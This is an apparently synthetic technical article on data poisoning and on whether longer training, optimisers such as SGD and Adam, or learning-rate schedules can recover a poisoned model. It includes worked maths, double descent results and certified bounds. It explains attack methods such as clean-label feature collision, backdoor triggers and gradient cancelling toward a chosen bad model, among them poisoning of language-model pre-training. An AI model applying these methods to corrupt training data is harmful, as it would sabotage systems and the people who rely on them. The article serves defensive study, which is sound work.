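# Whether longer training and standard optimisers can recover models from poisoned data

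## Poisoned data, gradient training and what counts as recovery

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves. The attacker adds or alters examples in a dataset, without touching the finished model, and the victim trains on that dataset as usual. Many large datasets come from the open web or from users' uploads, and few developers can check every item. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the threat as particularly relevant to deep learning.

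A developer who has not found the poison in a training set can still change how long the model trains, which optimiser it uses and how large the optimiser's steps are. These changes take little effort and do not require identifying any poisoned examples. Whether they can recover a classifier depends on the kind of poison and on what counts as recovery.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The function's behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers, which are written together as θ. The loss measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the training labels, and training searches for values of θ that make the loss small. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) notes that nobody can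 solve this problem exactly for neural networks with a reasonable amount of computation, so practitioners use step-by-step methods that usually work well enough.

Poison enters through the loss. Let p be the poison fraction, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. The average loss over the whole training set is then

L(θ) = (1 − p) · C(θ) + p · Q(θ)

where C is the average loss on the clean examples and Q the average loss on the poisoned ones. This mixture is the poisoned objective. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, start their analysis from the same formula. The developer sees only L. Nothing in the training procedure separates the two terms.

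The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the full dataset for every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients into gₜ, and updates the parameters:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜgₜ

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass over the whole training set, which takes 391 steps with 50,000 images and batches of 128.

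Most practitioners add momentum, a running total of past gradients. In one of the forms that Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, give, it reads

uₜ = γuₜ₋₁ + gₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ

With γ = 0.9, a constant gradient builds up to ten times its size, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel. Another common form of momentum adds γ times the previous step to a fresh gradient step. The two forms agree only while the learning rate stays constant. Just after a tenfold cut, the second form still carries over most of the old, larger step.

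Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, also keeps a running average of gradients, and adds a running average of their squares. For each parameter separately it computes

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The third line corrects for both averages starting at zero. The suggested defaults are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The last line divides the average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so the gradient's scale does not affect the step size. A parameter whose gradient is always 10 and one whose gradient is always 0.001 both move by about α per step. Steps get shorter when successive gradients partly cancel, because the average in the numerator shrinks while the average of squares does not.

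A learning-rate schedule is the rule by which the step size (η or α) changes during training. A developer might hold it constant, cut it tenfold at chosen epochs, or let it decay as α/√t, which Kingma and Ba use in one of their experiments. Choi and colleagues argue that naming an optimiser specifies little unless one also states which of its settings the developer tunes. If ε is very large, the denominator in Adam's last line barely varies and Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum. On their definition, Adam with the default ε and Adam with a tuned ε are different optimisers, so a comparison of "SGD" with "Adam" on poisoned data is ambiguous unless it states which settings were tuned.

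### What the attacker wants

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs of all kinds. For example, an attacker could corrupt enough of the training images for a handwritten digit classifier that the trained model confuses digits of every kind and is unusable. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call this indiscriminate poisoning in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "availability poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

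In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the model's output on one chosen input, or a few. For example, they may want it to label one particular photograph of a dog as a cat. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for doing this. The attacker starts with real cat photographs and changes the pixels slightly until the network's internal representation of each one is close to its representation of the dog photograph. The altered pictures still look like cats and carry the label "cat". A model that trains on them tends to extend the cat region of its internal space to include the dog photograph. The attack has little or no effect on how the model labels other dogs.

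A backdoor is a learned rule that gives the attacker's chosen label whenever a trigger pattern is present. The standard example comes from Gu and colleagues: a street-sign classifier reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit. To plant the rule through data alone, the attacker puts the sticker on some training images and labels those images "speed limit". They must then act a second time, after training, by placing the sticker on a real sign. (Gu and colleagues also allow for an attacker who runs the entire training process. Someone who can only contribute data has far less power.)

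Attacks also differ in what the attacker may change. A label-flip attack changes only the labels, while a clean-label attack, such as the cat example above, alters the pixels of images whose labels are correct.

Any assessment of recovery should distinguish poisoning from plain labelling mistakes. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the random label flip as a draw from all the labels other than the true one. Suppose there are ten classes and 40% of cat photographs are mislabelled this way. The label "cat" remains on 60% of them, and each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 4.4%. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would still answer "cat", and would do so until the errors reached 90%. If the errors all pointed to "dog", the answer would change at 50%. This assumes that the model learns frequencies and does not memorise individual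 photographs, which neural networks can do. Random flipping has the same effect whether a careless annotator or an attacker does it, since the training data are the same.

Crafted poison differs from random errors because the attacker computes each example with the victim's training in mind. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) states the task for a simple classifier as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the victim finds the parameters that minimise the loss on clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the poison's labels are fixed in advance, and the attacker chooses its features so that those parameters give the highest possible loss on the clean data. Random errors partly cancel because they push the parameters in many directions, but an attacker who solves the outer problem can choose poison whose effects add up.

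This is one reason to be wary of the poison fraction as a measure of how hard an attack is to withstand. Schwarzschild and colleagues also object to it because the same percentage means very different numbers of examples in different datasets. One percent is 10 images in a set of 1,000 and 500 in a set of 50,000.

### Three things that "further training" can mean

Claims that a model did or did not recover with more training are often not comparable, because they refer to different arrangements of the data.

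In the simplest setting, the poisoned set is fixed. The attacker crafts the poison once, before training begins, and the developer trains for more epochs on the same data. The poisoned objective is therefore the same at epoch 500 as at epoch 5, and every epoch includes all the poisoned examples.

A stronger attacker keeps crafting new poison as training proceeds. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker who knows the current parameters at every step, but not the clean half of the batch. The attacker uses a separate sample of similar data to work out which images would most harm the current model, and adds these up to a set share of the batch. The training objective is therefore no longer fixed, and each extra step gives the attacker another chance to add poison. This requires far more access than slipping files into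 a dataset, such as being a participant in a shared training scheme. The survey by Zhao and colleagues also has a category of "dynamic" attacks, but most of its examples are backdoors whose trigger varies from image to image.

The developer may also continue training the poisoned model on examples that the attacker did not touch, so that Q drops out of the loss and only C remains. The question is then how much of the damage persists in the parameters once no example reinforces it. Practitioners call this fine-tuning, but the term does not always imply clean data. In the fine-tuning scenario of Cinà and colleagues, the attacker may have altered the later data. Gu and colleagues consider another variant, in which a user downloads a backdoored network and retrains it for a different task.

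If a model recovers after further training on clean data, that is not evidence that more epochs on the original poisoned data would have helped. Failure against an attacker who adapts at every step also does not show that recovery from a fixed poisoned set is impossible.

### Recovery against a matched clean run

A poisoned classifier that reaches 90% accuracy may have recovered completely or may still be five points short, depending on what the same classifier would have scored without the poison. Halder and colleagues, who work on language models, train a clean model alongside each poisoned one, with the same architecture, amount of data and schedule, and compare the two on the same held-out clean data after the same amount of training. Matching the amount of training matters most here, because if a poisoned model improves between epoch 100 and epoch 200, a clean model may improve as much,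 leaving the gap unchanged.

Recovery is a return to the clean accuracy and low attack success rate of a matched model trained without poison. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-bearing or targeted inputs that receive the attacker's label. Both measures are necessary because a poisoned model can match a clean one on accuracy. For example, a clean run might classify 94% of ordinary street signs correctly and mistake 1% of stickered stop signs for speed limit signs, while the poisoned run scores 94% and 98%. Gu and colleagues list unreduced validation accuracy among the attacker's goals, because a user who saw it fall would reject the model. Zhu and colleagues (2019) likewise point out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that overall performance does not reveal a targeted attack.

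The attack success rate is also inadequate on its own. A model so badly trained that it labels every picture "yield" has an attack success rate of zero. A model trained on clean data need not have a rate of zero, because a sticker can hide part of a sign and cause that model to misclassify it too. When the target is a single photograph, the attack on each trained model either succeeds or fails, so researchers have to repeat it over many targets and starting models to calculate a rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues average over 100 such trials. Availability attacks are simpler to score because they have no trigger and, as NIST notes, the harm usually shows up in standard metrics such as accuracy.

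Clean accuracy also changes during a run, so it can be reported in two ways. Peak accuracy is the highest clean test accuracy at any epoch, and final accuracy is the clean test accuracy at the last epoch. A developer can try to get close to the peak by early stopping, which means keeping the model from the epoch with the best score on held-out validation data. A fair comparison of poisoned and clean runs compares peak with peak and final with final. If a poisoned run matches the clean run's peak but not its final accuracy, it produced a usable model at some point during training.

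### Four answers

The most pessimistic view is that the poisoned objective determines the outcome. Poison moves the minimum of the loss away from where clean data would put it, and a good optimiser converges to the shifted minimum. Training for more epochs or with a better optimiser would then only make the wrong model a more likely result.

Supporters of longer training can argue that clean examples usually far outnumber poisoned ones, and that a bad score at epoch 20 may only mean that training is slow. Bouaziz and colleagues treat the slow-down itself as an attack, in which the attacker tries to stall learning to raise the victim's costs. A stalled model and a ruined model can look alike at any one epoch, so telling them apart requires further training.

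The opposite advice is to stop training earlier, on the theory that a network learns the broad patterns common to many clean examples before it fits the exceptions. If so, a run that ends badly may have produced a good model partway through.

The remaining option is to configure the optimiser better, by choosing between SGD and Adam, adjusting their settings, or changing the learning-rate schedule. These changes leave the poisoned objective as it is. However, a neural network's loss has many low points, and two models that fit the same training data equally well can still classify a stop sign with a sticker on it differently. If the optimiser influences which of these models training produces, its settings could matter even when the poisoned data are unchanged.

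## The case that the poisoned objective decides the outcome

The pessimistic argument applies to any optimiser that converges to a minimum of the poisoned objective L. How much it should worry a developer depends on how far the poison moves that minimum, and a formula gives this distance for small poison fractions.

### How far poison moves a minimum

Halder and colleagues derive the formula for a clean loss C with a well-defined minimum at parameters θ₀, where the gradient ∇C(θ₀) is zero. With p for the poison fraction, which they write as ε, a minimum of the poisoned objective has to satisfy

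(1 − p)∇C(θ) + p∇Q(θ) = 0

where Q is the average loss on the poisoned examples. Suppose the solution is θ₀ + d for some small displacement d. Close to θ₀ the clean gradient is approximately Hd. Here H is the Hessian of the clean loss, the matrix that records how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Its entries are large where the loss rises steeply and small where it is nearly flat. The poison's gradient is approximately g = ∇Q(θ₀) − ∇C(θ₀), in which the second term is zero. Dropping every product of two small quantities leaves Hd + pg = 0, so

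d = −pH⁻¹g

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. When the parameters do not interact, multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each component of g by the curvature in that direction.

The cost follows from d. Let R be the average loss on held-out clean data and G its Hessian at θ₀. The derivation assumes that θ₀ minimises R as well, so a small move has no first-order effect on R, and what remains is ½dᵀGd. (The ᵀ lays the column of numbers d on its side, so that the product is a single number.) Substituting for d gives the excess risk, the extra clean loss that the poison causes:

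R(θ₀ + d) − R(θ₀) ≈ (p²/2) · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

Neither formula contains a learning rate, a momentum setting or a number of epochs. The excess risk grows with the square of the poison fraction, so going from 1% poison to 2% quadruples it. Because of the H⁻¹ factors, poison moves parameters furthest in flat directions, where the clean data barely constrain them.

A model with two parameters that do not interact shows how this plays out over time. Both parameters start at 0. The clean loss for each is ½h(θ − 1)², with its minimum at 1, and the poison loss for each is ½(θ + 1)², with its minimum at −1. The curvature h is 1 for the first parameter, the steep one, and 0.01 for the second, the flat one. The poison fraction is 0.05. Setting the gradient of the mixture to zero gives

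θ* = (0.95h − 0.05) / (0.95h + 0.05)

which is 0.90 for the steep parameter and −0.68 for the flat one. Clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by nineteen to one, yet they have little influence on the flat parameter, because their weight there is only 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, against 0.05 for the poison.

Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), each parameter follows θ(t) = θ*(1 − e^(−rt)), where r = 0.95h + 0.05 and t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The rate r is 1.00 for the steep parameter and 0.0595 for the flat one. The last column of the table gives the clean loss of a matched run without poison.

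| Time | Steep parameter | Flat parameter | Poisoned objective | Clean loss | Clean loss, matched clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.530 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.57 | −0.04 | 0.178 | 0.098 | 0.073 |
| 5.6 | 0.90 | −0.19 | 0.118 | 0.0125 | 0.0045 |
| 20 | 0.90 | −0.47 | 0.112 | 0.0159 | 0.0034 |
| 50 | 0.90 | −0.65 | 0.111 | 0.0185 | 0.0018 |
| Limit | 0.90 | −0.68 | 0.111 | 0.0191 | 0 |

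The clean loss falls from 0.505 to a minimum of about 0.0125 near time 5.6. It then rises by about half, to 0.019. By time 5.6 the steep parameter has almost settled, while the flat one has moved only 28% of the way to a bad value. The poisoned objective keeps falling, so a developer who watches the training loss sees steady progress. Even at its lowest point, the poisoned run's clean loss is nearly three times that of the matched clean run.

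The example also shows where the displacement formula becomes inaccurate. At θ₀ the poison gradient g is 2 for both parameters, so the formula predicts displacements of −0.1 and −10. The true values are −0.1 and −1.68. The second prediction is far too large because the formula ignores the curvature that the poisoned examples add. Halder and colleagues prove the result only for sufficiently small p, which in a flat direction means p well below the curvature.

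Backdoors are an extreme case of the same effect. If ordinary images never contain the trigger, a parameter that responds only to the trigger does not affect the clean loss, so its clean curvature h is zero. The minimum in the example is then exactly −1, the value that the poison alone would produce, for any poison fraction p above zero. Less poison only slows the approach to this minimum, because the rate r now equals p.

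In practice there is usually some opposing force, such as a penalty on large parameters. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, works out its effect for kernel ridge regression, a method that scores a new input by its similarity to the training examples and penalises complicated fits. Its loss has a single minimum, so the pessimistic argument applies in full. Suppose that m nearly identical poisoned examples carry a label with numerical value y, and that they dominate the model's behaviour near the trigger. They then change the score of a trigger-bearing input by

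k₀ · y · m / (c + km)

where k₀ is the similarity between that input and the poison, k is the poison's similarity to itself, and c is the strength of the penalty multiplied by the number of training examples. With k = 1 and c = 50, 50 poisoned examples produce half of the largest possible effect and 450 produce 90% of it. A weaker penalty lets fewer examples do the same work.

### When training ends before the minimum

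Real training runs usually end before the flattest directions have settled. Halder and colleagues pre-trained language models under these conditions at a range of poison fractions, alongside matched clean models, and measured damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between when it predicts the next word or word fragment.

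The increase Δ approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ K · pᵃ, where K is a constant. The exponent a would have been 2 if the models had behaved like the smooth one-minimum case, but the fitted exponent was not a whole number and drifted during training. It started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. Filtering the data helps less when the exponent is low. Removing half of the poison reduces Δ by three quarters when a = 2, but only by half when a = 1.

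Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth loss with a well-behaved minimum cannot generate a fractional exponent, so at least one assumption behind the displacement formula must fail in these runs. The explanation they propose is that training time is finite. In a direction with curvature λ, H⁻¹ contributes a factor of 1/λ. Training for a time T replaces that factor with

(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

which is close to 1/λ in steep directions and close to T in very flat ones. No direction can therefore contribute a factor larger than T. In the two-parameter example, the flat parameter's factor is 4.8 at time 5.6, against 16.8 in the limit. Short training limits the poison's influence in exactly those directions where the displacement formula makes it largest.

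Longer training then has two opposing effects. The part of the clean signal that the model has not yet learned shrinks like T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows like T^γ, with β larger than γ. Under these assumptions, the gap between the poisoned and the clean model is smallest at a time proportional to p^(−1/(β+γ)), and more training after that widens it. With less poison, that time comes later. For example, if β = 1 and γ = 0.5, cutting the poison fraction p a hundredfold would delay it about twentyfold. In a less favourable case, the clean training text and the evaluation text differ to begin with. Both main terms then grow with training time, so no intermediate length of training minimises the gap.

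This matches the pattern in the two-parameter example, but it is weak evidence about classifiers because the models predict text and the outcome is perplexity, not accuracy or attack success. The power law was measured, but its link to training time is a modelling hypothesis. It requires that the loss is roughly quadratic around a late checkpoint, that very flat directions are common, and that the training runs happened to last about as long as the crossover time. Halder and colleagues checked the claim about flat directions numerically on a 168-million-parameter model, and they describe the hypotheses as an open question.

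They also solve a regression model exactly and find that the damage from poison depends on how much data there is per parameter. Each example informs a single parameter, and some rare examples carry unusually strong signals. The learner caps extreme values at the level that minimises the damage. For one setting of how rare the strong examples are, the damage is proportional to p^0.5 when each parameter has only a few clean examples, and to p when it has very many. Cutting the poison a hundredfold would therefore reduce the damage tenfold in the data-poor case and a hundredfold in the data-rich case, compared with ten-thousandfold under the displacement formula. The reduction is smaller in the data-poor case because a single poisoned example can control a parameter that has few clean examples to outweigh it.

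Granziol provides some direct evidence on classifiers. He planted a backdoor in 110-layer image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Adding a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the pixels change weakened the backdoor but reduced accuracy. Extending training from 90 to 450 epochs raised the training accuracy again and made the backdoor more effective. The pessimist would predict both changes, since they are signs of a closer fit to the poisoned objective. However, the paper's introduction lists longer training as something that improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety, so the result does not show that the extra epochs were harmful on balance. The longer runs also spent five times as long at each learning rate, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more epochs from that of the schedule.

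### How much poison a chosen bad model needs

So far the poison has been given and the question has been where the minimum goes. An attacker would rather start from a bad model and find poison that leads training to it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when this is possible. Their condition is that the bad model, with parameters w, must be a stationary point of the poisoned objective, meaning a point where its gradient vanishes:

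(1 − p)∇C(w) + p∇Q(w) = 0

This is the equation from the displacement formula, but the parameters are now fixed and the attacker solves for the poisoned examples that make up Q. The method, gradient cancelling, starts from copies of clean training images and repeatedly adjusts their pixels to bring the left-hand side as close to zero as possible. It needs only gradients at w, so it takes much less computation than attacks that differentiate through the victim's whole training process.

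For the condition to hold, the average poison gradient must point exactly opposite to the average clean gradient and be (1 − p)/p times as large, so a smaller poison fraction p requires a larger poison gradient relative to the clean one. The ratio is 19 at p = 0.05 and 99 at p = 0.01.

In least-squares regression with unrestricted data, a single extreme example can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so any target model is reachable with any poison fraction above zero. Classifier losses are more restrictive. In a two-class linear model with the standard logistic loss, shrinking all the parameters of a bad model w usually lowers the clean loss, because the model becomes less confident in its wrong answers. To hold w in place, the poison must push towards larger parameters, which requires examples whose labels match w's predictions. But an example that w already classifies with great confidence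 has almost no gradient, and one at the decision boundary gives no push in this direction. The largest push that any single example can give, measured along w, is about 0.28.

This yields a threshold. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples must be at least

τ = w · ∇C(w) / 0.28

where the numerator is the push that the clean data exert against w. If the numerator is 0.14, the attacker needs one poisoned example for every two clean ones, or a third of the whole training set. If it is negative, any amount of poison is enough. For a two-class linear model and an attacker who can use any input at all, reaching the threshold is both necessary and sufficient. For neural networks a corresponding condition is only necessary, so an attacker may need more.

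Lu and colleagues tested the attack by building poison for several target models, then retraining from scratch to convergence on the clean and poisoned data together. The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points, and the target column gives that loss for the bad model the attacker aimed for. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs, and the ResNets are standard image networks.

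| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Target | Poison at 3% of clean count | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

These results are the best experimental support for the pessimistic view because the retraining ran to convergence. More epochs on the same data would have changed the models little.

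A dataset below the threshold is not necessarily safe, however. The threshold is the amount of poison at which one particular bad model becomes reachable, and other bad models may need much less. For the ResNet-18 target, Lu and colleagues report τ = 1.29, which would make poison 56% of the training set. They calculated it with the two-class constant because it predicted results better. The bound they prove for ten classes is about four times lower, which corresponds to roughly a quarter of the training set. Yet poison making up less than 3% of the training set lowered the network's accuracy by 13.7 points.

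The attack also relies on the attacker knowing the victim's architecture and having the clean training data. In the MNIST experiments, the poisoned images could contain pixel values outside the range of real images. A defender could clip these values to that range without changing the training, and doing so reduced the damage to logistic regression at 10% poison by more than half, from 63.8 points to 26.8.

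### Guarantees for a whole training run

A stationarity condition describes a possible end point of training but not the steps leading to it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the parameters at every step. Given a fixed training procedure and a limit on the attacker, such as at most n changed labels, the method calculates a range for each parameter that is certain to contain its trained value for any dataset within that limit.

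In the fastest version, each parameter starts as a single known number. At every step, the method computes the lowest and highest gradient that each example could have, given the current parameter ranges. It then updates both ends of every parameter's range, allowing for the worst choice of n altered examples in the batch. After the last step, the parameter ranges give ranges for the model's outputs on a test image. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted attack can change that prediction. The guarantee covers one initialisation, one order of the data and one set of hyperparameters.

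More steps make these ranges wider. If a parameter has a curvature of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, two real runs on the same data get 10% closer with each step, because both are approaching the same minimum. But the range update applies the largest possible gradient to the lower end of the range and the smallest to the upper end, so the range gets 10% wider with each step. Over 100 steps, the distance between the real runs shrinks by a factor of about 38,000, while the range grows nearly 14,000-fold.

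The size of this artefact is clear in a small test by Sosnin and colleagues, in which the attacker could flip one label among 128 training points. The fast method took two seconds and produced parameter ranges with a total width of 340. An exact calculation for the same run took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15. Sosnin and colleagues also found that the fast method often needed larger batches or fewer epochs to give useful guarantees, and that its bounds deteriorated sooner at a higher learning rate. A wide range only means that the method could not rule out harm, so these results are not evidence that long training harms a poisoned model.

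Where the bounds are tight enough to be useful, they count against the idea that the poisoned objective always decides the outcome. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of a retinal-scan classifier on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which came from a new and possibly mislabelled class. For that run, the fine-tuned model was guaranteed to be more accurate than the original as long as the attacker could mislabel fewer than about 600 scans per batch.

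### One minimum or many

The pessimistic argument is correct for a strongly convex loss, meaning its curvature stays above some positive value in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared size of the parameters has such a loss. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, and gradient descent with suitable step sizes reaches it from any starting point, so the choice of optimiser affects only how quickly the model gets to the poisoned minimum. Random label noise is a partial exception, because it can move the minimum without changing which class gets the highest score.

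Neural networks do not fit this description, because a large network can often fit every training example, including the poisoned ones. If some setting of the parameters makes both C and Q zero, it minimises both the poisoned objective and the clean training loss, so the poison has not forced any trade-off on the training data. Any damage is in how the network treats inputs that it did not train on, which can differ between settings with the same training loss.

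A small example shows how the optimiser can then affect the result. Suppose an attacker puts both a sticker and a coloured tint on every poisoned image, and no clean image has either. On a poisoned image, the model's score for the attacker's label is a + 2b, where a is the weight on the sticker and b is the weight on the tint, a feature twice as strong. Training pushes this score to 1. Every pair (a, b) with a + 2b = 1 fits perfectly, so the minima form a line.

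Starting from zero, SGD changes b twice as fast as a, because the gradient for b is twice as large, and it stops at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Adam divides out the size of the gradient (apart from its small constant ε), so it changes both equally and stops at a = b = 1/3. An image that has only the sticker gets a score of 0.2 from the SGD model and 0.33 from the Adam model, even though the training data and the final training loss are the same. But if the attacker uses the full trigger, both models give a score of 1.

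The poisoned objective determines what a well-trained model does on inputs that closely resemble the poisoned examples, and a backdoor's trigger makes new images resemble them. The optimiser has more influence over a targeted attack, because the target photograph is not in the training set and the model's answer depends on how it generalises to that photograph. Even then, the harmless minima are not necessarily easy to reach, although many minima exist. The method of Shafahi and colleagues places the poisoned images close to the target photograph in the network's internal representation, so a model that fits them tends to mislabel the target as well.

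## The case for training longer

The argument for more epochs is strongest when the wrong labels are spread evenly across the wrong answers. The correct label then stays the most common one for each kind of image, even at high rates of corruption, so a model that keeps training has a consistent pattern to learn from.

### Counting the labels

The earlier example of mislabelled cat photographs follows from a general rule. If a share q of the labels moves to wrong classes chosen uniformly at random and there are K classes, the correct label leads as long as

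1 − q > q / (K − 1)

This gives the limit of 90% for ten classes. If all the moved labels go to one class, the condition becomes 1 − q > q, which gives a limit of 50%. With 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 moved at random, 4,000 of the 5,000 cat photographs in the training set would keep the label "cat" and about 111 would be labelled "dog".

| Labels moved | Correct label | Each wrong label, if spread evenly | The wrong label, if all go to one class |
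|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

A similar calculation applies to the gradients. On average, moving 20% of the labels to wrong classes has the same effect as leaving 77.8% of the images alone and giving the other 22.2% a random label from all ten classes. A tenth of those random labels are correct, which brings the share of correct labels back up to 80%. The random labels contain no information about the images. They pull the model towards equal probabilities for all classes, which lowers its confidence but does not favour any wrong answer. The remaining 77.8% of the gradient points the same way as on clean data.

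This reasoning is about averages, but a large network can memorise the wrong labels one by one because those labels stay the same in every epoch. Supporters of longer training therefore need evidence that a network can fit wrong labels and still classify new images well.

### Test error that falls twice

The main evidence comes from epoch-wise double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises for a while and then falls again as training continues on the same data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues first reported it in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained ResNet-18 image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels changed uniformly at random to wrong classes. They trained for 4,000 epochs, or about 1.56 million steps, using Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.0001.

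The effect of longer training depended on the size of the network. In sufficiently wide networks, test error fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent, with the peak around when training error approached zero. Medium-sized networks could only just fit the training labels by the end, and their test error fell and then rose, so the best model came from partway through training. The smallest networks never fitted the labels, and their test error kept falling. With 10% of labels wrong, test error could end up lower than at its first minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues also found double descent in a five-layer network trained with SGD, and under several learning-rate schedules.

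Network size also mattered in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), which used convolutional networks, 20% noisy labels and again 4,000 epochs. Networks above a threshold width went through double descent. The test error of narrower ones did not fall in that time, so a developer could train a small network for thousands of epochs without any benefit.

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) studied how much label noise the effect requires. They trained ResNet-18 networks with SGD at widths of 4, 32, 64 (the standard size) and 92, and randomised between 0% and 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels. They averaged ten runs for each combination of width and noise level. With clean labels, test error fell throughout training at every width. The two narrowest networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level.

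In the two wide networks, double descent appeared only once about 2.5% of the labels were noisy, and at that level the bump in test error was no bigger than its usual fluctuations. Test error was lowest at the end of training when label noise was 2.5% to 5% for width 64, and 2.5% to 7.5% for width 92. At 10% noise, both networks had a strong second descent, but the error stayed above its first minimum.

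This last result conflicts with Nakkiran and colleagues' result for 10% noise. They trained their ResNets with Adam, while Stephenson and Lee used SGD, but neither comparison shows that the optimiser caused the difference. The highest noise level at which training longer beats stopping early is therefore uncertain.

A second descent also does not necessarily mean that the model has recovered. The term describes a fall from the run's own peak, and a model can improve on its worst epoch, or even on its first minimum, and still perform much worse than a matched clean run.

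### Why error might fall again

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the pattern using effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Training for longer raises this number. When it roughly equals the size of the training set, the network can only just fit the data, and there is effectively one way to do so. Fitting the wrong labels then disrupts predictions on other images. When the number is much larger, many parameter settings fit the data, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with little effect on other predictions.

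Stephenson and Lee instead propose that some useful features are slow to learn and mostly free of noise. They work this out for a linear model, which learns each direction in the data at a speed proportional to the variance x in that direction. With very small steps, the expected test error from one direction after time t is

e^(−2xt) + (σ/x) · (1 − e^(−xt))²

The first term is the signal the model has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has learned, where σ is the noise level. Stephenson and Lee put noise only in the fast directions.

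Two directions are enough to reproduce the pattern. Suppose the fast direction has x = 1 and σ = 0.5, and the slow one has x = 0.01 and no noise. The total error starts at 2 and falls to 1.31 at around time 1.1, as the model learns the signal in the fast direction. It then rises to 1.41 by about time 4 as the model fits the noise there, before falling towards 0.5 as the model learns the slow direction. Without noise, the error would end at zero, so the noise does permanent damage even when the second descent succeeds.

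Changing σ in this example also reproduces the noise regimes. When σ is below about 0.2, the error never rises. Above about 1.6, the error rises and falls again but ends higher than its first minimum.

Stephenson and Lee tested the idea on ResNet-18 in two ways. They first reduced the training images to their 100 strongest components, which account for 90% of the variance. Double descent disappeared, as expected if the weaker components cause the final fall, but the network also became less accurate. In the second test, they took networks from different stages of training and used an approximate formula to set the last layer's weights to the values they would reach at convergence. This also removed double descent, and it gave a lower test error than ordinary training at every nonzero noise level they tried, up to 40%.

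The formula uses the same noisy labels, so a developer could apply it without any clean data. A developer may therefore be able to get much of the benefit of very long training from the last layer alone, at least under random noise. Stephenson and Lee also see the result as a counterexample to the effective model complexity explanation, because the procedure becomes able to fit more examples than the training set contains without a peak in test error.

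In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, and tracked the clean and mislabelled examples separately. The largest network, with seven layers, learned only the clean examples in its first 100 epochs. Over the next 6,900 epochs, it also learned the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. The test loss fell again from epoch 7,000 to epoch 100,000, even though the network still fitted the wrong labels.

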